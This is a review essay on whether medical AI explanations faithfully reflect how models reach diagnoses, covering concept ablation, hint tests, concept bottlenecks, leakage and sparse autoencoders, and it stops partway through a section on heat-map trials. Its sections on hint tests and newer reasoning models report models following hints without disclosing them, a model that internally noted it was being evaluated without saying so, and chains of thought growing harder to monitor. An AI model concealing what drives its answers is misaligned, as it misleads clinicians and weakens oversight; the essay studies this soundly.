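In the worked example, a newborn girl whose mother took lithium has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose "low parathyroid hormone" as the most likely further finding and cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart anomaly, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder that can cause all these abnormalities) and an underactive parathyroid. Removing the facial features did not change the answer, but removing the heart anomaly changed it to the "double bubble sign", which indicates a blocked bowel. Three of the five removals changed the answer, giving a score of 0.60.

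Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid, do not appear among the findings in the case as printed. The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome as the diagnosis, and the underactive parathyroid restates the model's answer, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. Of the three cited concepts that do describe the patient or her mother, only one changed the answer when deleted.

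Across all six models, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. This share averaged 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. It also tended to be lower when a model repeated its answer more consistently over ten runs (a correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues call the gap between right and wrong answers a correctness paradox. They interpret it as a sign that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language. If so, clinicians should be most suspicious of the reasons given for confident, correct answers.

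### How a faithful explanation can score zero

A model may have used a finding even if removing it doesn't change the diagnosis, because the remaining findings can be enough on their own. This should happen often in textbook cases, which usually contain several findings that point the same way.

Suppose a question describes a patient with sudden chest pain on one side, no breath sounds on that side and a visible lung edge on the X-ray. Three invented models diagnose a pneumothorax and cite all three findings. The first column of probabilities below is for a model that needs only one of the findings to make the diagnosis. The second is for a model that adds up the evidence, starting with log-odds of −3 for pneumothorax and adding 2 for each finding. The third is for a model that ignores the findings and bases its diagnosis on the patient being a tall, thin young man.

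| Findings left in the question | Any one finding is enough | Findings add up | Findings unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 95% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 95% |

Removing a single finding leaves every model's probability of pneumothorax above 50%, so the answer never changes and all three explanations score 0 out of 3. But the explanation is faithful for the models that use the findings and false for the one that relies on the patient's build. Recording probabilities would identify the model that adds up evidence, because removing one finding lowers its probability from 95% to 73%. Removing all the findings would identify the model that ignores them, because only that model would still diagnose a pneumothorax.

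Redundancy could also produce the correctness paradox. Suppose the model that adds up evidence answers 100 questions, of which 75 are clear ones with three findings and 25 are borderline ones with two. Removing any one finding from a clear question doesn't change the answer, so the score is 0. Removing either finding from a borderline question lowers the probability of the model's original answer from 73% to 27%, which changes the answer, so the score is 1. If the model's probabilities match its accuracy, it gets about 71 clear and 18 borderline questions right, and the average score for those answers is 18 ÷ 89, or 0.20. It gets about 4 clear and 7 borderline questions wrong, with an average score of 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64.

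Every explanation in this example is faithful by construction, yet right answers score less than a third as high as wrong ones. The example also reproduces the link with consistency, because the model would repeat its answer in 95% of runs on clear questions and 73% on borderline ones. Bolla and colleagues also found higher scores on harder questions, as this account would predict. Their reading could still be right, because a model that takes shortcuts on easy questions would produce the same pattern, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

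Answers also change by chance. Bolla and colleagues separately reworded each question three times without removing any clinical detail. Comparing those results with the results of removing details gives a rough idea of how much any edit changes each model's answers.

| Model | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
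| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a stated reason did. The comparison is loose because rewording alters every sentence, while a deletion alters only a few words. Still, some of the 23.3% must be noise, which would make the true share of influential concepts lower, while redundancy would make it higher. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their score can err in either direction. Deleting findings that the model had not cited would have been a useful comparison. If those deletions changed the answer just as often, the model's citations would not indicate which findings mattered.

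Their finding that different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of cited concepts has a similar problem. Runs of the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, although their reasoning texts were close in meaning. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how the models name or select concepts. Two models can also cite different findings and both be faithful if each finding supports the diagnosis.

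In this experiment, an answer was more likely to be wrong if removing one finding changed it. Whatever the cause, clinicians could treat such a change as a warning, much like low confidence. A high "causal faithfulness score" would then be a reason to doubt the diagnosis, although the name suggests the opposite.

### Tests that come closer

Measuring probabilities is the easier of the two remedies. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel and Heess (2024) measured the total shift in the model's probabilities over all the options instead of counting changed answers. On three language tasks, with models from the Llama 2 family, this captured aspects of faithfulness that the count had missed. Matton and colleagues applied a similar measure to medicine, but they too removed one concept at a time. They acknowledge the problem with this, using a question about a patient with anorexia as an example.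 With the statement that she is anorexic deleted, a model can still infer the eating disorder from her belief that she is fat and her refusal of hospital meals. The explanations mentioned the disorder every time, but its measured effect was close to zero, which may partly explain the low scores on this question.

Although redundancy can hide the influence of a finding that the model used, it cannot make an ignored finding look influential, so it cannot explain the cold apartment example. When removing a concept changes the answers a great deal and the explanations do not mention that concept, they have left out something that influenced the answers.

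*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a combined score for medical explanations, and one component of it tests the joint removal of findings. The model names the five keywords most important to its answer, and the experimenters delete all five together. If the model does not then report that it lacks information, the component is zero. If it does, they delete the keywords one at a time, and the component is the share of those deletions after which the model answers "unknown". The joint deletion therefore determines only whether a model can score above zero. A model that passes it still gets a low score if it correctly keeps its diagnosis when four good findings remain.

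The results from six small models were erratic. Llama 3 scored 0.76 on this component with one dataset and 0.18 with another, while Gemma scored 0.00 and 0.47. Meditron reached 0.59 on the first dataset largely because it tends to answer "unknown" by default. Another component rewrites the model's explanation to support the opposite answer and gives a higher score if the model switches, but a model that follows any text it is given would also switch.

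The overall score is the harmonic mean of plausibility P and faithfulness F, 2PF ÷ (P + F), so a model cannot make up for poor faithfulness with convincing prose. On the first dataset, Gemma scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness, which gives an overall score of 0.36, where an ordinary average would give 0.51. This is a sensible way to combine the two, but the overall score is no more reliable than the tests used to measure F.

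When the evidence is an image, an experimenter can remove all of it at once. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but supplied no X-ray. Every model reported abnormal findings every time. No redundant evidence remained that could explain these findings, so they must have come from something other than an X-ray. A fluent, detailed account of visual findings is therefore no evidence that a model used the image, although the test doesn't show that models ignore images they are given.

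### Why hint tests escape the objection

A hint test works in the opposite direction, establishing what influenced the answer before examining the explanation. The researcher adds a hint, sees the answer change to the option it favours, and then checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. Redundant evidence may keep a hint from having any effect, but such cases are not counted, and an answer rarely changes to the hinted option by chance.

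Afolabi and colleagues added a one-line hint naming one option as the correct answer and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it in most cases.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
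| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed wrong hints about as often when it mentioned them as when it did not. Mentioning a hint could still help readers by showing them where the answer came from. The researchers detected mentions by searching for set phrases such as "based on the hint", which would miss subtler wording, so the reported mention rates of zero are lower limits. Another cue, placing the right answer at B in every worked example, had almost no effect on these models, so they had little influence to disclose.

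Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the correct answer may well know it. Likewise, a language model that reads the referral letter for the emergency physician's patient should give some weight to its report that another doctor treated a pneumothorax. But if the model bases its diagnosis mainly on the letter and its explanation describes only a lung edge, the physician, who has read the letter herself, would mistake the first doctor's repeated opinion for a second, independent one. Nothing on her screen would warn her if that doctor was wrong.

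Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any short verbal account must leave things out. They ran hint tests on three small models with general reasoning questions, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed because they didn't mention the hint. Many of the same chains passed other tests. In some settings, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed up to 60% of the answers, so the text had influenced those answers. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a letter that mentions a pneumothorax might lead a model to describe a lung edge, which might then lead it to the diagnosis.

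They further argue that many omissions are due to chance. When they sampled 16 explanations of the same hinted answer, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once. A model would reach 89% if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, since 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.89. A clinician normally reads one explanation, which at that rate would omit the hint 87% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50% even with 16 attempts, and for hints in the form of hidden data tags or visual marks, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for any of the models.

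The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is sound, and it affects what a failed hint test can prove, since the rest of the explanation may describe real steps. But it makes little difference to a clinician deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, because the explanation leaves out the decisive influence either way.

### Newer reasoning models

Young repeated the hint experiment in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions covered general knowledge and graduate-level science. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

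These figures are much higher than the 25% and 39% of the year before, partly because of differences in the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in this one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. A second method of judging the same responses gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. It is therefore safer to compare models within one study than across studies.

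How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint was an answer key obtained without permission, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The last two resemble a colleague's view in the notes and the system's own earlier report on the same patient, which a hospital system would receive every day.

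Where the acknowledgement appears may matter most to a clinician. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the working texts and 28.6% of the final answers, according to a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A hospital that displays only the final answer would hide most of these disclosures from clinicians. Showing the working text would restore them, but clinicians would then have several pages to read for each patient.

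### Editing the reasoning itself

These experiments all change the question. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) kept the question and image fixed and edited the model's reasoning instead. They asked two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, about radiology images, changed one clinical detail in each model's own chain of thought, such as the side or severity of a finding, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, suppose a model says there is fluid on the lung, and its reasoning is edited to say there is none. If the model relies on its reasoning, its answer should change from yes to no.

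The results depended on how the researchers returned the edited reasoning to the model. When they presented it as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 33.3% of cases. When they inserted it as text the model had just written and had the model complete the answer, the figure was 73.5%. MedGemma's figure rose less, from 55.9% to 61.6%. A test that only shows a model its altered reasoning can therefore greatly understate how much the reasoning matters. With the second method, the written reasoning influenced most answers in both models, which counts against the view that chains of thought have no effect on answers.

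A high score here is also a drawback, because a model passes by trusting the text over the image. The edited detail usually contradicts what the model first wrote about the image. Both models relied on the text even more when a plain grey square replaced the image, which suggests that the real image had partly limited this reliance. Edits to left and right changed the answer least often, and this mismatch between reasoning and answer is a problem for a physician deciding which side of a chest to treat.

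### Training and prompting for faithfulness

Ordinary training does little to reward faithful explanations, so some developers now reward them directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that alters a prompt, then checks whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the altered factor. The model earns a reward when both happen or neither does, so it should learn to mention the factors that changed its answer and omit those that did not. The study aims to test whether this behaviour carries over to new data and other kinds of alteration. That is the main thing to establish for medicine, because training cannot cover every misleading cue in a patient's notes.

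A reward based on flipped answers also has the redundancy problem. If a developer computed I by deleting one finding at a time, every finding in the three-finding pneumothorax question would score 0, even for a model that uses all three. Training would then teach that model to stop mentioning its actual reasons. Deleting findings together or measuring changes in probability would give better labels but would take more computation.

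Rewarding models only for right answers has not been enough to make their stated reasons faithful. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that this training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When the training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

Changing the prompt is easier than retraining the model, but it can bring explanations closer to human judgment while making them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain an answer by editing the input so that their own answer would change. An edit is faithful if the answer does change. Larger models produced faithful edits more often. When the prompt used a rationale to guide the models, their edits became smaller and closer to what people consider important, but changed the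 models' answers less often. A hospital that chose its prompt by asking clinicians which explanations they preferred could therefore end up with less faithful ones.

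## Language models built or opened up so their reasons can be read

If a model could reach a diagnosis only through reasons that a clinician can read, hospitals would have less need to test the reasons it states. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues for building such models instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues mainly that an explanation matching everything a model computes would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it matches the model for 90% of patients, a clinician cannot tell whether her patient is among the other 10%.

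This argument works well against explanations that imitate a whole model, such as a few rules fitted to a network's outputs. It is less convincing against a statement about one patient, which can be true without reproducing the network. An example is "Erasing the chest drain lowers the network's predicted probability of pneumothorax from 90% to 20%."

Rudin also points out that people often have information an opaque model lacks, but cannot judge how much that information should change the model's score. A readable sepsis model would show how much of the risk came from lactate, so a clinician could discount that amount for a patient who has just had a seizure. A hospital that adds an explanation method to an opaque model must troubleshoot two models instead of one.

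Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as age and blood results. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and reading the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Coverage is a harder problem, because someone has to choose the readable terms in advance, while a language model that takes in the referral letter, the blood results and the X-ray can use details that nobody listed.

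### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a network that calculates its answer in two stages:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The encoder g turns the image x into a list of scores c, one for each named concept, usually between 0 and 1. The predictor f, usually a weighted sum, computes a diagnosis from those scores alone. The main advantage of this design, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), is that a user can overwrite a concept score and have f recalculate the diagnosis. The main drawback is that the training images need labels for every concept as well as for the diagnosis.

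Suppose the emergency physician's X-ray goes through a bottleneck with three concepts. The predictor starts with log-odds of −4 for pneumothorax and adds each concept's score multiplied by its weight.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible lung edge | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| No lung markings beyond the edge | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
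| Chest drain | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Starting value | | | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Total log-odds | | | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Probability of pneumothorax | | | 89% | 35% |

The physician follows the supposed lung edge and sees that it continues outside the ribcage, so it must be a fold of skin. She sets that score to 0, and the probability falls from 89% to 35%. If she then finds lung markings beyond the line and corrects the second score too, the probability falls to 5%.

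The weights can also reveal a fault before anyone uses the system on a patient, which a heat map cannot do. With the weights in the table, a drain alone gives a probability of only 5%. If the drain's weight were 6, a drain alone would give 88%, and anyone checking the model could see the fault in one number.

The physician had to make two corrections because the predictor treats the two findings as separate, although a pneumothorax causes both. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) makes this criticism of standard bottlenecks, which calculate the disease from the findings even though the disease causes the findings. A model that represents how the findings depend on the disease could lower the second score as soon as she corrects the first.

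Correction could help more when the encoder is wrong more often. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested a bottleneck for cancer imaging in which only 10% of the training data had concept labels. It then replaced every wrong concept score with the true value. This raised the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a healthy one, by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. No clinician took part. Software used the true values to find the wrong scores, so these gains are upper estimates of what a clinician might achieve.

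A real clinician has to find the wrong scores herself, and they differ from patient to patient, as *ReCAP* (2026) points out. If each score is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a list of 13 concepts will contain at least one wrong score for about half of patients, and a list of five will for 23%. ReCAP and related methods request concepts one at a time and stop once they have enough evidence, so the clinician has fewer findings to check.

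### Accuracy against ordinary models

On knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that bottlenecks were more accurate than standard networks. The paper also derives why this can happen, for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. With a very large training set,

excess error of bottleneck ÷ excess error of standard model ≤ [(k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²] ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

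Excess error is the error above the unavoidable minimum, k is the number of concepts, and d is the number of inputs. σ_Y² is the noise in the answer once the concepts are known, and σ_C² is the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and equal noise, the ratio is at most 0.505, so the bottleneck has at most about half the excess error. It does better because it estimates how the noisy answer depends on 10 concepts instead of 1,000 inputs. But this assumes that the concepts contain all the information the inputs have about the answer, and the coverage objection is that they may not.

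Elsewhere, bottlenecks have often done worse than opaque models and needed people to specify the concepts by hand, according to *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022). Yang and colleagues instead had the language model GPT-3 propose a large pool of concepts. On 11 image datasets, these bottlenecks were 11.7% more accurate than opaque classifiers when each class had only one training example, and comparable when there were more. Longer lists of automatically generated concepts can recover accuracy, but they give a clinician more to read, and perhaps nobody has checked that each score measures what its name suggests.

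### Leakage

A bottleneck guarantees that the diagnosis comes from the concept scores, but those scores may also contain information that their names don't describe, called leakage.

Suppose 100 X-rays all show a thin line near the top of the lung. In 50 the line is the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and in the other 50 it is a skin fold. The encoder gives the concept "thin line" a score of 0.9 if the image also contains a chest drain and 0.8 if it doesn't. Drains appear in 45 of the pneumothorax images and 5 of the skin-fold images. A physician would take both scores to mean that the line is there, but the predictor treats 0.9 as a 90% chance of pneumothorax and 0.8 as a 10% chance.

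*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the true concept label, ĉ is the model's score, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis. In the example the label leaves an even chance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the score reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

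The physician would find the line and confirm the concept. She would not see the drain's influence in the weights either, because it is hidden in the weight for the line.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor would prevent this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to unrounded scores, but notes that they also carry useful information about uncertainty. After rounding, a barely visible line and an obvious one would count equally.

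Leakage is hard to notice because it can occur without reducing accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) observes. The paper's test keeps only the concepts least related to the answer and trains two simple classifiers to predict that answer, one from the concepts' true labels and one from the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the answer much better than the labels do, they contain information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

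*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a blunter test: it shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that still diagnoses accurately must be passing the diagnosis through its concept scores in some other way. A second test replaces the model's scores with the true concept values and checks whether accuracy falls. The paper's own design, which represents dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage, while a label-free bottleneck, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly.

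Some published evidence of faithfulness does not rule out leakage. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) reports that setting high concept scores to zero reduced the diagnostic AUC to as little as 50%, which is chance, and presents this as confirmation that the explanations are faithful. This shows that the diagnosis depends on the scores, but the thin-line model would lose accuracy in the same way, because erasing its scores would also erase the information about the drain.

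### Whether readable concepts help people catch errors

The best evidence on this comes from non-clinicians. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 online participants. In the first, each person classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and the model was right about eight. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's answer, and others also saw six concepts, such as time pressure or a request to reply. Some of the participants who saw the concepts could also change them and watch the answer update.

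Participants' accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with concepts, whether or not they could change the concepts. The three forms of help did not differ significantly. On the emails that the model got wrong, however, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the answer. A safety check needs this kind of improvement, which barely shows in average accuracy. The result is fragile, since each person saw only two wrong answers and the difference barely reached significance (p = 0.047).

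The second experiment used photographs of two sparrow species. Across both experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks helped more than the model's answer alone only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and participants actively used the controls. An emergency physician may find a chest X-ray difficult, but bottlenecks may still not help because a faint lung edge is hard to identify. Wrong concept scores also seemed to reduce trust in the model, which could help if it made people check more carefully.

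Clinical evidence is more limited. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) describes a questionnaire, designed with medical professionals at University Hospital Tübingen, in which participants could move sliders to change the probabilities of the 13 anomalies used to reach a diagnosis. Its trust ratings cannot show whether the sliders helped anyone catch a wrong diagnosis. Dermatologists have taken part in reader studies of a melanoma system with a related form of explanation, which names the diagnostic criteria that dermatologists themselves use.

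### Concept bottleneck language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built concept bottlenecks into language models that classify text. ChatGPT listed concepts for each possible answer, and a separate program scored how similar each training text was to each concept. The researchers trained a layer of the language model to reproduce these scores, then used a weighted sum of that layer's outputs to give the answer. They tested the method on reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, not medical text.

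| Dataset | Bottleneck with raw concept scores | Bottleneck with corrected scores | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News articles (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The corrected version matches the ordinary model to within about half a percentage point. But the correction uses the right answer to edit the concept scores in the training data:

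corrected score of concept i = original score, if it is positive and ChatGPT listed concept i for the true answer; otherwise 0

If developers trained a diagnostic model this way, "chest drain" might be on the list for pneumothorax. For a training patient with a drain and a fully expanded lung, the correct label is "no pneumothorax", so the correction would set the drain's score to zero even though the drain is there. The layer would learn to give "chest drain" a high score mainly when a pneumothorax is likely. The score would then partly reflect the diagnosis rather than the drain, and this leakage would come from the training labels. The correction added 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on average, so the claim that readability barely reduces accuracy depends on it.

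In an experiment on the Yelp reviews, Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced", and the model's classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews did complain about the price, which gives a rough idea of how well the concept's name fitted. For the other 21%, either the second model missed the complaint or the concept was responding to something else.

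Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer without named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such layers as a way for information to reach the answer without passing through the concepts. To limit this, Sun and colleagues trained the unnamed layer so that a classifier could not recover the named concepts from it. Switching on a concept then produced matching text 76% to 95% of the time on the four datasets, compared with 21% to 69% without this training.

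In the news experiment, though, the named concepts were just the four topics: world, sport, business and technology. In a medical equivalent, "pneumothorax" might be a named concept while the unnamed layer determined every supporting finding. Crowd workers rated the classification model's explanations, and no clinician has yet tested a concept bottleneck language model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can be applied to a model that already exists. At each layer, the model's internal activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers have generally found hard to interpret one by one. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, give the basic equations:

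h = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ_i |h_i|

Here x is the internal activity, h lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the activity rebuilt from those features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises differences between x and x̂, and the second penalises feature strength, which keeps most features at zero. Training sets the weights W and the constants b, while researchers choose λ to balance the two penalties.

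The second penalty can favour merging two features into one. Suppose the activity for a patient with a drain and a lung edge is (3, 4). A drain feature along (1, 0) with strength 3 and a lung-edge feature along (0, 1) with strength 4 rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5 also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. If drains and lung edges usually occur together in the training images, the autoencoder can lower its loss by merging them, even though the physician needs to tell them apart.

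Abdulaal and colleagues used a refined version of this method in SAE-Rad, a system that writes radiology reports. They trained it on an image encoder's activity for about 240,000 chest X-rays, which produced 49,152 features. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature after reading the radiologists' reports on the images that activated it most. For a new X-ray, the software collects the descriptions of the active features, and a language model combines them into a report.

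SAE-Rad scored 34.3 on identifying 14 chest findings, compared with 22.5 for CheXagent, a conventional radiology model, and 41.6 for MAIRA-2, the strongest system in the comparison. Opening up the model in this way meant lower accuracy than the best conventional system, although SAE-Rad used much less training data and computing power.

Abdulaal and colleagues call their framework, SAE-Rad, verifiably faithful to the image encoder. The feature strengths come from the encoder, but a language model describes the features using reports on other patients. A feature that responds to the plastic of a chest drain would be most active on X-rays of patients treated for pneumothorax (air around the lung), whose reports mention both the drain and the pneumothorax. If the language model described that feature as "pneumothorax", a patient with a drain and an expanded lung would get a report of pneumothorax.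 One specialist radiologist checked 165 sentences from 30 reports by three systems, and SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer edits than the others. The study did not test whether seeing the features would help a radiologist find a mistake.

Later work measured how many features have usable descriptions. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, extracted 16,384 features from MAIRA-2. GPT-4o described each feature from the text of 50 examples, without seeing the X-rays. A language model then used each description to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. One of the best descriptions, which scored 0.96, was of text about placing or removing a chest tube.

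That would be a valuable feature for the emergency physician's case, but a good description only tells us when a feature is active, not how it affects the report. To test its effect, Bouzid and colleagues strengthened or suppressed selected features while MAIRA-2 was writing. Some changes affected only the intended finding, some altered other parts of the report, and some had no visible effect. A label such as "chest tube" therefore cannot be read as a reason for the diagnosis until such an experiment has confirmed it.

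The number of features is another obstacle for clinicians. *PSF-Med* (2026) used an autoencoder to study why MedGemma's answers change when a question is reworded. About 77 features were active for each fragment of text, so an answer of 100 fragments would have about 7,700 activations. Images may be easier to summarise. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found that 10 features could recover up to 87.8% of the full image representation's performance on later tasks. The lost performance would matter if the 10 features omit rare findings.

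*MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma to name the features of a medical image model, but says that medical experts still need to validate such features. None of these studies tested whether clinicians who see the features make better diagnoses.

Researchers have also begun to question whether autoencoders are necessary. They use them because they believe a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons can be understood without a second model to separate their concepts. If this holds for medical models, researchers could avoid the merging problem, but they would still have to name each neuron correctly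 and test its effect.

### Translating internal activity into text

A newer approach produces sentences instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to turn a piece of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to preserve information about the activity.

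In the emergency physician's case, such a tool might produce "patient already treated for pneumothorax, chest tube in place" while the model's explanation mentioned only a lung edge. She would then have reason to suspect that the chest tube or the referral letter had influenced the diagnosis. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this in its output. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

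They also state that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. A description could contain a false detail that makes no difference to the rebuilding, and a reader could not recognise it. Even an accurate description covers only the information present at one point in the network, and the diagnosis may not depend on that information. Only an ablation test could establish whether it does. No clinician has yet tested these descriptions.

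*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that developed the method, has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. The team has turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

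One reason Lindsey gives for this urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hospital that moves to a newer model may therefore get more accurate diagnoses, but with written reasoning that leaves out more of how the model reached them.

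## Experiments with heat maps, marked regions and similar cases

Few experiments with medical images compare AI diagnoses with and without explanations and also report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted heat maps. Their answers cannot show whether the maps helped anyone find a mistake.

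### A heat map that showed the fault

The most direct test gave clinicians a faulty AI whose heat maps showed the fault. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. They assessed two patients unaided and six with an AI's scores for the three diseases. About half of the participants also saw Grad-CAM heat maps.

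For three of the six patients, the scores came from a deliberately biased model. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more and made standard predictions for the other two diseases, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*.

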